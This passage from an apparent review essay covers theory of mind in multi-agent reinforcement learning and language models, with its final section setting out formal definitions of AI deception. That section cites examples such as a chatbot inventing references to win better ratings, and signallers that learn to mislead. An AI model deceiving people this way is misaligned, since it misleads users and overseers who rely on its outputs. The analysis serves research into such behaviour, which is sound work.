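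The usual worry is that this would have us attribute mental states to too many things. We could say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is colder, but "it turns the heating on below 20 degrees" predicts just as much. A reasonable compromise is to attribute a mental state when doing so correctly predicts something that the simpler description misses. In the room with two entrances, we could test this by changing the partner's reliability and seeing whether the agent responds. Followers of Morgan and of Dennett could agree on that experiment despite starting from different assumptions.

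Sceptics and followers of Dennett would disagree about two agents with identical policies but different internal workings. On Dennett's view, both agents have the same beliefs. Treating their beliefs as the same may be enough to predict what they do now, but the internal difference could matter once somebody retrains them, because the same new experience might change them in different ways.

### Messages that nobody uses

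An agent that announces its plans seems to have a listener in mind. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, showed that this impression can be wrong. They distinguish two things that communication requires:

- Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does.
- Positive listening means that some message from another agent would change how the agent behaves.

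In one study, researchers trained pairs of agents on matrix games in which each agent could send a symbol before acting. Both agents saw both players' payoffs, sending a symbol carried no penalty, and the players' interests partly conflicted. When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. When the researchers drew new payoffs at random for each round, the agents seemed to learn to do so. In one pair, an agent clearly signalled which action it was about to take.

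To measure this, the researchers used speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))], summed over all actions and messages

This measure is zero if the message reveals nothing about the action. It was well above zero in these games, and higher than for random messages.

A further test checked whether agents responded to each other's messages. It kept the game fixed, substituted each possible message in turn, and measured how much the other agent's action probabilities changed, a measure called the causal influence of communication. In 89% of games with two actions per player, and 99.9% of games with eight, changing the message had almost no effect.

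They also trained new agents whose messages were replaced by random symbols before either agent saw them. The messages could no longer help either agent, but the messages the agents chose still matched their actions about as well as before. The table gives speaker consistency for this and two other variations.

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
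| Random symbols delivered instead of messages | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message layer left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The last two rows show why the effect occurred. Each agent normally used one network to choose both messages and actions, with a separate output layer for each. To choose actions well, the shared part of the network had to learn to distinguish situations that called for different actions, so even an untrained message layer tended to send different symbols in those situations. When agents used separate networks for messages and actions, most or all of the correlation disappeared.

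The listeners had little reason to pay attention to the messages, because they could already see the payoffs. When Lowe and colleagues trained other networks to predict an agent's action, including the agent's message made little difference to accuracy. The experiment shows that a correlation between messages and actions is poor evidence that an agent is trying to inform anyone, but agents might still pay attention to messages containing information they could not get otherwise.

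Measures can also fail to detect real communication. One measure, instantaneous coordination, looks for a correlation between one agent's message and the other's action, averaged over many games. Suppose player 1 always truthfully announces its action, and player 2's best response is to copy that action in half the games and do the opposite in the rest. Even if player 2 responds correctly to every message, it takes each action half the time on average after either announcement, so the measure is zero.

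Removing the communication channel can also give misleading results. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so performance may drop without the messages even if the messages contained nothing useful.

Listening is only weak evidence of social cognition. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand", and an agent that turns left whenever it receives symbol 3 would meet it. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, treats high causal influence as enough for communication. That standard is reasonable, but an agent can meet it without treating the symbol as evidence of what the sender knows. *Emergent Language* (2024), another survey, also counts an agent as listening if it processes a message and then disregards it. This seems closer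 to what we mean by listening in people, but an experimenter who records only actions could not detect it.

### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

Researchers could instead ask an agent directly what its partner will do. This is possible with language models, and Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most tests of theory of mind in these models do little more. They call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt rationally to others' behaviour functional theory of mind. They define both for POSGs:

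- The literal measure is the distance between the partner's actual actions and the predicted ones. It can also compare more abstract descriptions of behaviour, such as goals or beliefs.
- The functional measure is regret, Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ), where rₜ is the agent's reward at step t and r*ₜ is what the best possible response to that partner would have earned.

The simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, an agent that always plays paper scores 1 per round, while one that chooses evenly among the three moves averages 0, so its regret is 1 per round.

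The table shows how often each player correctly predicted its partner's move, its actual regret per round, and what its regret would have been if it had responded rationally to its own predictions. The first row shows a simple learning program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had used them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-based learner | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
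| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2 predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played hardly better than chance. Choosing evenly among the three moves is the game's Nash equilibrium and protects a player from exploitation, but it is a poor strategy against a partner who has played rock for dozens of rounds. In another test, Riemer and colleagues told a later model, Llama 3 70B, its partner's next action. Its regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the table-based learner, which had to learn everything by playing.

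The DeepSeek model, trained to reason at length before answering, had the opposite problem. It played very well, but its predictions were right only 64% of the time. It evidently wasn't basing its moves on the predictions it gave when asked. It also played less well against partners that copied its previous move, with its regret rising to 0.91.

These results support the sceptics' case against relying on what a model reports about its partner. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem as a gap between "knowing" and "doing". But the functional measure doesn't reveal much about cognition either, because a table-based learner that doesn't model other minds did almost as well as the best language model in the comparison and much better than the others.

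Riemer and colleagues accept this consequence. They think we should define an ability by the problem it solves, and they point out that reinforcement learners with and without an explicit model can express the same policies. Defining abilities this way is sensible for someone deciding whether to let an agent act on its own, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the agent represents its partner's beliefs.

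They also propose a way to measure how much a game requires agents to adapt. They take the best response to one randomly chosen partner, play it against another, and average the regret. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, the second partner is equally likely to make the move that the response beats, ties with or loses to. The regrets are 0, 1 and 2, so the average is 1. In a game where this number is close to zero, one policy suits every partner, so a high score is not evidence that an agent adapts to them.

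*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison in a richer environment, using 300 tasks in a simulated house where small teams of language-model agents have to move objects and operate furniture. Each agent knows different things, can enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. The functional score depends on whether the team completes the physical task. The literal score comes from questions at the end, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in.

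On the harder half of the tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues contrast this with an average of 45% on the belief questions, but this exaggerates the gap because the 45% measures success in a single attempt. On average, the models completed a harder task in a single attempt about 5% of the time. The gap is still large, but it is much less clear on the standard tasks.

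| Average over the seven models, single attempts | Completed the task | Answered the belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 19% | 19% |
| Hard tasks | 5% | 45% |

On the standard tasks, four of the seven models did better at acting than at answering the belief questions. The results for three of the models count some missing attempts as failures. Juneja and colleagues generated both the standard and hard sets mostly from examples that leading models had failed, with a higher share of failures for the hard set, so the models unsurprisingly acted worse on the hard tasks. More surprisingly, they answered the belief questions much better there, which suggests that the two sets differ in more than how hard it is to act on a belief.

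The researchers' examination of 40 failures is more informative. They attributed 37 to problems with tracking or sharing what each agent knew. In one case, an agent that knew which cabinet was the target told its partners only after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong cabinet. The researchers had already excluded tasks that agents could not complete when they all had full information, so physical difficulty is unlikely to explain most failures. But an agent that shares information too late, a pattern the researchers call "withheld information", may have misjudged what its partners knew or planned badly.

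### False-belief tests

People who think better tests can answer the sceptics often begin with the false-belief test from child psychology. In its best-known version, Sally leaves a ball in one place, and Anne moves it while Sally is away. The child then has to say where Sally will look for it. Because the ball is no longer where Sally believes it is, a child who reports its actual location will fail.

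In 2018 Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues gave a version of this test to a neural network that watched other agents move around a small grid. According to *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (Bianco, Rigato and colleagues, 2024), the observed agents could see only part of the grid, and the network learned to predict what they would do and what beliefs they would report. It came to predict that an agent that had not seen its target move would act on its outdated belief.

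Passing a false-belief test shows that the observer takes account of what the other agent has and hasn't seen, but not how it does so. The observer could make the same prediction using the rule "agents go to where they last saw the target", which doesn't involve belief. Psychologists have a similar dispute about infants. Bianco and colleagues note that some researchers think 18-month-olds pass these tests because they expect people to act efficiently towards a goal, which is simpler than understanding what people believe. Rabinowitz and colleagues' network also learned about beliefs partly from the agents' own reports, so it had more help than an agent in Commons Harvest would get.

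Language models may also have seen similar stories in training. *ToMBench* (2024) compares their success to that of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small movements by the people around it. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) finds that most researchers who have examined theory of mind in language models reach sceptical conclusions, and argues that the field has lacked a formal definition of what it is testing for.

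Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, make a different criticism. People have to decide whether a situation calls for reasoning about someone else's beliefs before they do it, and a test question about what Sally thinks lets them skip this step. A POSG has an advantage here because nothing in it tells an agent to consider its partners' beliefs. But as Wagner and colleagues point out, success can show theory of mind only if the task requires it, and agents often find shortcuts.

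### Looking inside the agent

Jaderberg and colleagues used simple statistical models called probes to read facts about the game from the internal states of their Capture the Flag agents. Hieu Minh Nguyen reports in a survey in *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), that researchers have also used probes to recover story characters' beliefs from the internal states of language models.

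Probes can show that information about a belief is present, which behaviour alone can't do. One of their main weaknesses is that a probe may instead detect something correlated with the belief, such as the true state of the world. Nguyen notes that even a very small model accurately represented beliefs from an omniscient viewpoint, but beliefs from that viewpoint always match the truth. A convincing probe therefore has to work when the other agent is mistaken.

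The network may also contain information that it doesn't use for the purpose we have in mind. In Lowe and colleagues' agents, the part of the network that produced messages contained information about the agent's next action, but this was because the same part also chose the actions.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a representation by changing it and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes. According to Nguyen's survey, when researchers altered language models' internal states along the directions that their probes had found, the models' answers to false-belief questions changed significantly. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the altered states affect the answers. But it covers only answers to questions, which, as Riemer and colleagues found, may have little connection with how a model acts.

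Doering and colleagues designed their network to make this kind of intervention easier. The network predicts which of 24 places a simulated pedestrian will walk to. Each pedestrian has preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed. The network first estimates these preferences and beliefs from past walks, then predicts the destination using only those estimates and the current path, so the researchers could edit an estimated belief or preference directly.

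Changing a pedestrian's preferences affected the network's predictions much more than changing a belief. Replacing the estimated preferences with a preference for, say, getting food raised the probability that the network gave to places of that kind by an average of 15 to 34 percentage points, depending on how the new preference was constructed. Changing a belief by marking the pedestrian's actual destination as closed lowered that destination's predicted probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. For familiar pedestrians, the evidence for this drop became borderline after adjusting for the many walks that came from the same individuals.

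A version of the network without the belief estimates predicted destinations almost as accurately as the full one. Good predictions therefore did not show whether the network was using beliefs, and the researchers had to edit the beliefs to find out.

The researchers also compared the network's predictions after each edit with what the simulated pedestrian would do if its mind changed in that way. The network's first choice was right in only 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the type of edit and the setting, although the correct destination was among its top five more often than expected by chance. An edit can therefore push predictions in the right direction even if the network does not accurately model how the pedestrian would respond.

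Doering and colleagues chose what the network would represent and trained it with the pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences, so their experiment can't show that such representations arise by themselves. The network also only observes, and neither it nor the language models in the steering experiments had to act among partners whose interests partly conflicted with their own.

The same method could work in a game where agents do act. In Overcooked, researchers could alter an agent's internal record of how fast its partner chops vegetables and see whether the agent gives the partner a different job. They would need to compare this with random changes of the same size, since a network may behave strangely after any unfamiliar change. They should also check other choices that depend on the partner's speed, such as when to come back for the vegetables. If all of these choices changed appropriately,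 the record would be much more like a belief about the partner than if only the choice of job changed, which might reflect a learned habit for assigning jobs.

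## Does hidden information make agents reason about one another?

When part of a game is hidden, a player can learn from watching the others, and in theory it may need beliefs about their beliefs. But training rewards an agent only for its return, and in many games that hide information, agents can do well without doing either. Most research on the question uses Dec-POMDPs, where all players share one reward.

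### Winning at StarCraft without looking

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, is a set of 14 battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, sees only what is near it, and fights alongside its teammates against an army run by the game's own AI. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained some agents that saw nothing of the battle and received only the current step number and their own ID. These agents could learn only what to do at each step, which is called an open-loop policy.

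On several maps, the open-loop agents won as often as agents that could see. On others they won less often but still did well. There were only four maps where they failed to learn a good policy with either training algorithm.

Open-loop policies worked because each battle always began with the same units in much the same places. When events are this predictable, an agent can learn by trial and error which action works at each step, however much of the map is hidden.

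Ellis and colleagues therefore distinguish ordinary partial observability from "meaningful partial observability", in which one agent observes something that matters for another agent's choice and that the other doesn't know and can't infer from its own observations. SMAC had little of this, because units could see further than they could shoot. A unit could approach the enemies it saw and attack them.

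The new version, SMACv2, draws the units and their starting positions at random, and open-loop agents did not learn a good policy on any of its maps. A harder variant also hides enemies. The first unit to see an enemy can keep seeing it, but in the recommended setting its teammates never can.

At first this restriction made little difference. SMAC gives each agent a list of the actions it can take, which includes attacking an enemy only if that enemy is in range. An agent could therefore favour attacking and rely on the list to rule out impossible targets. Once the researchers removed the list, agents struggled to win when enemies were hidden from teammates, although they came close to solving some of the same maps when every unit could see the enemies. Agents may still get information that designers think they have hidden, as they did here from the list of actions.

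### Making oneself predictable

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) introduces the Prediction Game, which seems impossible to play well without modelling others. At every step, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts what the other three are choosing. Each agent sees only its two neighbours' actions from the previous step. All four share a reward for correct predictions.

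The researchers trained agents with and without memory. They also trained blind versions of both, which received no observations, not even of their own past actions. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed rules.

| Agents | Score with the agents they trained with | Score with two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and observations | 9.97 | 4.80 |
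| Observations only | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Memory network, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Memoryless network, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did almost as well as the rest because all four could settle into fixed habits. If one agent nearly always plays the same action, the others can learn to predict it without looking. The agents had learned to be predictable, which is a brittle convention. With unfamiliar partners, the agents that could see and remember did no better than the blind ones, within the uncertainty of the scores.

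Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside two fixed partners from the start. Each fixed partner repeats an action for a set number of steps, moves on to the next, and after the last action starts again from the first. One with a cycle length of three might play 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0. The starting point varies between episodes, so an agent cannot match the partner by repeating a fixed sequence learned in training. An agent that sees only the last action can guess that the partner will repeat it, which in this example is right two times in three. An agent with memory can also learn when the partner will switch.

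This time the agents with memory learned to predict their partners, the memoryless agents did worse, and the blind agents failed. The networks were already capable of tracking their partners, but the original game did not require it. They still learned to track only a repeating cycle, so a subintentional model of the partner, in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's terms, would be enough.

### Private codes in the kitchen

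The cooperative soup-making game Overcooked has been a popular test of coordination with strangers, although in its original form both cooks can see the whole kitchen. Researchers compare an agent's self-play score, earned with its training partner, to its cross-play score, earned with agents from separate training runs. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found an average self-play score of 163 and a cross-play score of 59 on a layout called Counter Circuit.

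Most of the earlier failures happened because unfamiliar partners led the agents into situations they had never seen, not because their conventions clashed. The researchers trained more agents in self-play and changed only the situations in which episodes began, taking these from recordings of separately trained agents playing together. The cross-play score rose to 140, although no agent had trained with an unfamiliar partner. People who played with older Overcooked agents could cause similar failures just by leaving plates on several counters. Some agents then stood in a corner, or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

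Gessler and colleagues designed Overcooked V2 to require more than this. The cooks can see only part of the kitchen. An indicator shows which soup to make, but it may be visible to only one of them. In some layouts, a cook can press a button that reveals the recipe, for a small penalty. In others, the cooks find out whether they understood each other only when they deliver a soup, so strangers have to work out a code as they play.

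In self-play, the agents learned to pass on the recipe. They might, for example, signal it by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. But agents from other training runs had learned different signals. In the simpler of the two layouts that require a new code, agents scored 145 in self-play and −81 in cross-play (scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points). Training from more varied situations, which had helped a lot in the original game, raised the cross-play score only to −55.

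Hiding the recipe made the agents communicate without making them consider what a particular partner would understand. Two agents that learn a code together can each follow it out of habit. One puts an onion on the counter when the indicator shows onion soup, and the other cooks onions when it sees the onion there.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined how common such shortcuts are in 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks. Besides Overcooked, the benchmarks included MPE, in which simple particles move around a plane; SMAX, a faster remake of SMAC; MaBrax, in which each agent controls part of a robot's body; and the card game Hanabi. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, with and without memory, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

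Several of their measures use conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), which is how much X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z. Here aᵢ is player i's action, oᵢ its current observation, and hᵢ its whole history, including that observation. The main measures are:

- The memory gap is the average return of agents with memory minus that of memoryless agents trained in the same way.
- History–action relevance is I(past; aᵢ | oᵢ), where "past" means what player i saw and did before the current step, or its network's summary of this. It measures how much the past reveals about the player's action beyond what its current observation reveals.
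- Private information flow is I(hᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ). It measures how much player i's history reveals about player j's action to someone who already knows player j's history.
- Directed action information measures how much player i's past reveals about player j's next action, beyond what player j's own past reveals, averaged over the episode. It leaves out both players' current observations.

As an example of history–action relevance, suppose a light shows left or right with equal probability, then goes out, and an agent must move to the side it showed. The current observation is blank, so the past supplies one bit of information about the action. If the light stayed on, the past would add no information.

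The researchers counted memory as useful if it significantly raised returns and the agents' actions also depended on their history. For the other measures, they compared each value with its average after shuffling the actions within each episode. The table gives the number of scenarios that passed.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory raised returns | Private information flow | Directed action information |
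|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| SMAX, maps in the style of SMACv2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 30 |

The researchers found some dependence on history in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised returns in only 16 of them. Agents often carry information about the past that doesn't improve their play.

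The most surprising result is from Hanabi, where memory raised the score by only 0.28 points out of a possible 25, and the difference wasn't significant. Players can see their partners' cards but not their own, and have to work out what they hold from a limited number of hints. Researchers often use the game to test theory of mind, because a player has to consider why its partner gave a particular hint.

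Playing Hanabi well may still require using information from earlier turns. In their earlier Hanabi experiments, Tessera and colleagues noted that the agents' observations included the entire discard pile, so the agents had less to remember. The researchers also think the two algorithms didn't use memory well in this game.

In Overcooked, the share of layouts with private information flow rose from 20% in V1 to 82% in V2. Tessera and colleagues take this as confirmation that the measure works, because V2's designers deliberately gave the cooks different information. In SMAX, the share was two thirds for both kinds of map, so the redesign may have added less private information than its designers intended.

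### Problems with the measures

The memory gap depends on both the game and how well each network trains. In nine of the eleven Overcooked V2 layouts, the typical agent with memory scored below its memoryless counterpart. The game alone can't explain this, because an agent with memory could always ignore its memory and play the same policy. Memory must have made training harder, which could also have hidden a real benefit from having it.

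Agents with memory can also score higher for reasons other than recovering hidden information. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots whose observations left out either their positions or their speeds. In several of these tasks, agents with memory outperformed memoryless agents that could see everything. The memoryless agents already had any information that memory could recover, so part of the advantage must have come from the type of network. The width of the networks and the number of games run in parallel also affected the results.

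Tao and colleagues propose comparing similar agents that receive different amounts of information. In the game Battleship, for example, one agent might see only whether its last shot hit, while another sees a record of every shot. If the second agent does much better, a good memory would help the first. This comparison doesn't depend on whether a particular memory network trains well.

Even when memory helps, the reason may have nothing to do with partners. Memory helped on all nine of SMAX's original maps, but some of the benefit might come from keeping count of the steps, since open-loop policies did well on many of the StarCraft maps that these imitate.

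Private information flow has a more basic problem. Its definition, I(hᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ), makes it exactly zero for any agents that choose their actions separately, each using only its own history. One agent's knowledge can affect another's choice only through something the other observes. Suppose player i sees the recipe and puts an onion on the counter as a signal. If player j sees the onion, the signal is already part of player j's history, so knowing what player i knew doesn't improve a prediction of player j's action. If player j doesn't see the onion, it can't respond to it.

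The positive values in the audit must therefore come largely from estimation error. An estimate based on limited data can't account for everything player j has seen, and may credit some of that history's influence to player i. Shuffling the actions doesn't correct for this, because it also breaks the link between player j's actions and its own history. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased, especially when histories are long.

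Some of the results are also hard to explain if the measure detects private information that matters. Hanabi failed the test, although each player's partner holds exactly the information that player needs, while all five robot tasks passed. The rise between the two versions of Overcooked may still reflect the redesign, since a hidden recipe affects what both cooks do. But Gessler and colleagues found better evidence that the cooks passed on private information. They saw the cooks signalling with ingredients, and these signals did not work with unfamiliar partners.

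Directed action information doesn't have this problem, because it leaves out what player j is seeing now, but it can still be positive when neither player influences the other. Suppose one soldier sees an approaching enemy a step before its teammate does, and each fires as soon as it sees the enemy. The first soldier's shot predicts the second's, but the second would have fired anyway. The audit's rule for this measure refers to "genuine causal influence", although the paper later says that its measures show statistical dependence, not causation. To show influence, an experimenter would have to change what the first soldier does and see whether the second responds, as Lowe and colleagues did with messages.

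The test for dependence is also lenient. A scenario passes if any agent, under any combination of algorithm and network, exceeds the average for shuffled actions. A measurement could exceed that average by chance about half the time, so the counts of 26 and 30 are probably too high.

None of this undermines the audit's main lesson that hiding part of the state doesn't guarantee that agents need to remember it or think about their partners. Results from Ellis and colleagues' open-loop agents and the blind agents in the Prediction Game support the same conclusion and don't depend on these estimates. But the audit describes policies from only two algorithms, and other algorithms might produce policies that use memory in ways these don't.

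### When the partner is unknown

Memory didn't help in any of the audit's Overcooked layouts, but Mon-Williams and colleagues found that it helped a great deal in the same game. The audit's agents trained with the same partners throughout and could get used to them. Mon-Williams and colleagues' agent met partners of different speeds and had to find out during each episode how fast its partner was.

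They also tested whether the agent could revise its view of a partner. Halfway through an episode, they swapped a partner that prepared ingredients quickly for one that served quickly. Soup production recovered after the change, and the agent moved the new partner to serving. The agent's internal state also came to resemble its state in episodes where the partner had been fast at serving from the start.

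In another experiment, the agent saw only its own position, its direction and the item it held. Its partners varied in how often they acted at random. The agent delivered an average of 9.4 soups per episode across five layouts, compared with 5.8 for an agent trained with only one partner and 1.1 for an agent without memory. It had apparently learned to judge its unseen partner by the effects of the partner's work.

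The agent that couldn't assign its partner's job kept even less information about the partner's speeds than the agent trained with only one partner. Together, these experiments are good evidence that agents can learn to model partners without any mechanism designed for it, but the models covered how competent a partner was, not what it believed or wanted.

Agents may also fail to learn about their partners when doing so would clearly help them. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 16-round guessing game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and can send Bob one of four letters. Each Alice has its own code for matching letters to numbers. Bob either guesses the number, gaining 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, or opts out for 0. Bob then learns the number.

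If every one-to-one code is equally likely, a Bob without memory can do no better than opt out every time, because a random guess loses half a point on average. A Bob with memory can opt out the first time it sees each of three letters, and then it knows the whole code. It averages about 13 points out of 16.

Ni and colleagues trained a single Bob with many Alices. As the number of Alices grew, Bob tended to settle on one policy for all of them instead of working out each one's code. Their method trains several specialists, each for a group of similar partners, and chooses between them by inferring what the current partner intends. It did better in the guessing game when there were many Alices. In Overcooked, it matched or beat a single all-purpose agent in six of seven layouts when the cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they couldn't.

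The intentions, which were 44 labelled subgoals such as picking up an onion from the pile, may have contributed less to this than the method's name suggests. Average performance was only slightly worse when the researchers replaced them with the game's six basic actions. Choosing the right specialist seems to depend mostly on predicting a partner's actions, and much less on representing the intentions behind them.

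The strongest results with strangers in Overcooked V2 come from programs written by language models. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the rules of each game and two hours to write a program that plays it. They told the models that the aim was to cooperate with independently written programs, but never showed them any of those programs. The models mostly tested their programs by having copies play each other, although Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote different partners to test its program against. The table gives average scores in the two layouts where strangers have to develop a code for communicating as they play.

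| | Simple layout, self-play | Simple layout, cross-play | Wide layout, self-play | Wide layout, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in self-play | 145 | −81 | 194 | −30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 | 214 | 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 | 231 | 218 |

Gessler and colleagues had thought these layouts would need fundamentally new methods. Some of the programs that Chirra and colleagues examined signal which code they will use, detect when a partner departs from it, and try another. They also contain explicit models of how a partner will respond, which researchers can read directly instead of inferring them from behaviour. But the language model reasoned only while writing the program and plays no part in the game.

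In a further comparison, the researchers kept the games and language models the same but asked for the highest possible score in self-play. The stronger models then wrote programs that did better with copies of themselves but lost more when paired with other programs. The hidden information was the same in both cases, but the models were no longer preparing for an unfamiliar program.

The independently written programs may work well together partly because models learn similar ideas from their training data. However, GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts, so it is less likely to have memorised solutions to them. The programs also worked well together in two new layouts.

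The Hanabi results are more mixed, and they show that a high score in self-play may not carry over to other partners. Agents trained with IPPO scored 24.5 out of 25 in self-play but only 4.0 with a bot that follows conventions used by human players. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored lower in self-play (20.6) but higher with the bot (14.9). When the model also received a written description of the conventions, its programs scored 20.3 with the bot.

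### Games with mixed incentives

A search found no comparable audit of games with mixed incentives. *The Memory Curse* (2026) bears on part of the question because it varies how much history language models see in social dilemmas. When the models answered without reasoning first, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma with a history length of 1, but only 25% of the time with a length of 80. Gemma-3-12B and two Llama models cooperated almost every time at every length. This kind of test can show that a model's behaviour depends on history, but not that the game requires memory or that the model uses the history to understand its partner.

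*M3-BENCH* (2026) uses another language model to grade the reasons agents give for their choices in mixed-motive games. This examines more than the outcome, but Riemer and colleagues found that what a model says about its partner may have little to do with how it plays.

The best evidence so far may be Weis and colleagues' experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which agents cooperated only if they had to work out what kind of co-player they faced. But the game was small, and almost nothing else in it was hidden.

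The results from shared-reward games may not carry over to games where interests conflict. In the Prediction Game, everyone gains if the agents become easy to predict. But in the two-move game of the signaller and the follower, with v = 0.4, the signaller would lose by becoming predictable, so the shortcut that worked for the blind agents would not last.

The audit's measures could also be misleading in such a game. In equilibrium, the signaller's moves reveal nothing about the goal, so any measure of how strongly its actions depend on its observations would be zero, even if it was hiding what it knew as well as the game allows.

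## When does a learned policy count as deception?

A poker player with a good hand can conceal it by keeping a straight face, or try to deceive the others by sighing so that they think it is bad. With people, the difference lies in what the player intends, which is hard to establish for a neural network. Researchers have proposed several standards for deception by AI systems, and the same behaviour can meet one and fail another.

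### Effects, selection and intention

The least demanding standard looks only at effects. An agent deceives if its behaviour gives another agent a false belief and it profits from what the other agent then does. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, start from this idea, which biologists developed to describe animal signals. Their formal definition calls a signal deceptive if three conditions hold:

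- The receiver's action benefits the signaller, or could do so.
- The action is reasonable given what the receiver believes.
- What the receiver believes differs from what the signaller believes.

This covers misleading actions and silences as well as false statements. It leaves out intentions, though the last condition still assumes that the signaller has beliefs.

Misleading effects can also be accidental. A chatbot that doesn't know the right reference may make up an impressive one and get a better rating for it. A stricter standard therefore counts behaviour as deception only if the agent learned it, or kept it, because it misleads. Chen and colleagues move to this standard when they separate deception from ordinary errors. They look for a signal that becomes more likely when it brings a larger reward, recurs in similar situations, and changes what the receiver believes and does.

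The strictest standard requires intention. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, set out definitions that Ward and others had developed for structural causal games. A game of this kind is a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which, together with the probabilities and the players' payoffs. The definitions are:

- An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would act differently if it observed that it was false.
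- An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. To test this, suppose that the outcome were guaranteed. If the agent would then be willing to switch to the other policy, it intended the outcome.
- Agent S deceives agent T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the statement, and S does not believe it.

The main example is an army that is strong with probability 0.9 and can defend or retreat. The enemy sees this choice but not the army's strength, and wants to attack only a weak army. The army earns 2 if the enemy holds back. It also earns 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

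In equilibrium, the army always defends and the enemy attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak army earns 2 by defending and would earn 1 by retreating, because the enemy would attack. If the enemy were never going to attack, the weak army would retreat and earn 3, so it defends to prevent an attack. The enemy acts as it would if it had seen a strong army, and would attack if it had seen a weak one. It therefore has a false belief, and the weak army has deceived it.

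But the enemy was already 90% sure that the army was strong, and it learns nothing from seeing the army defend, since every army defends. The weak army avoids correcting a mistake that the enemy would have made anyway. The formal definition counts this as deception because it requires S to cause T's decision, not T's belief.

In a second example, the signaller does create the false belief. It sees a number from 0 to 2 and names a number, and the other player bets on which one it saw. The signaller usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more if the other player bets on a particular wrong number. A signaller that lies only on those occasions is truthful 90% of the time, so the other player does best to believe it. When the signaller lies, the other player goes from thinking all three numbers equally likely to being 90% sure of a wrong one.

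These definitions refer only to behaviour, so researchers can apply them without looking inside the agent. But the test for intention depends on how the agent would adapt if its circumstances changed, and a trained network with fixed weights may not adapt unless the experimenter retrains it. For such an agent, intention is close to selection, because both depend on whether training would have produced the behaviour if it had not misled anyone.

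The difference between the two standards is easier to see in animals. A moth may have evolved wings that look like bark because they mislead birds, but it wouldn't change its wings if the birds went blind. Agents that can adapt during an episode, including language models, can show intention in a way the moth can't.

### The standards applied to the feint

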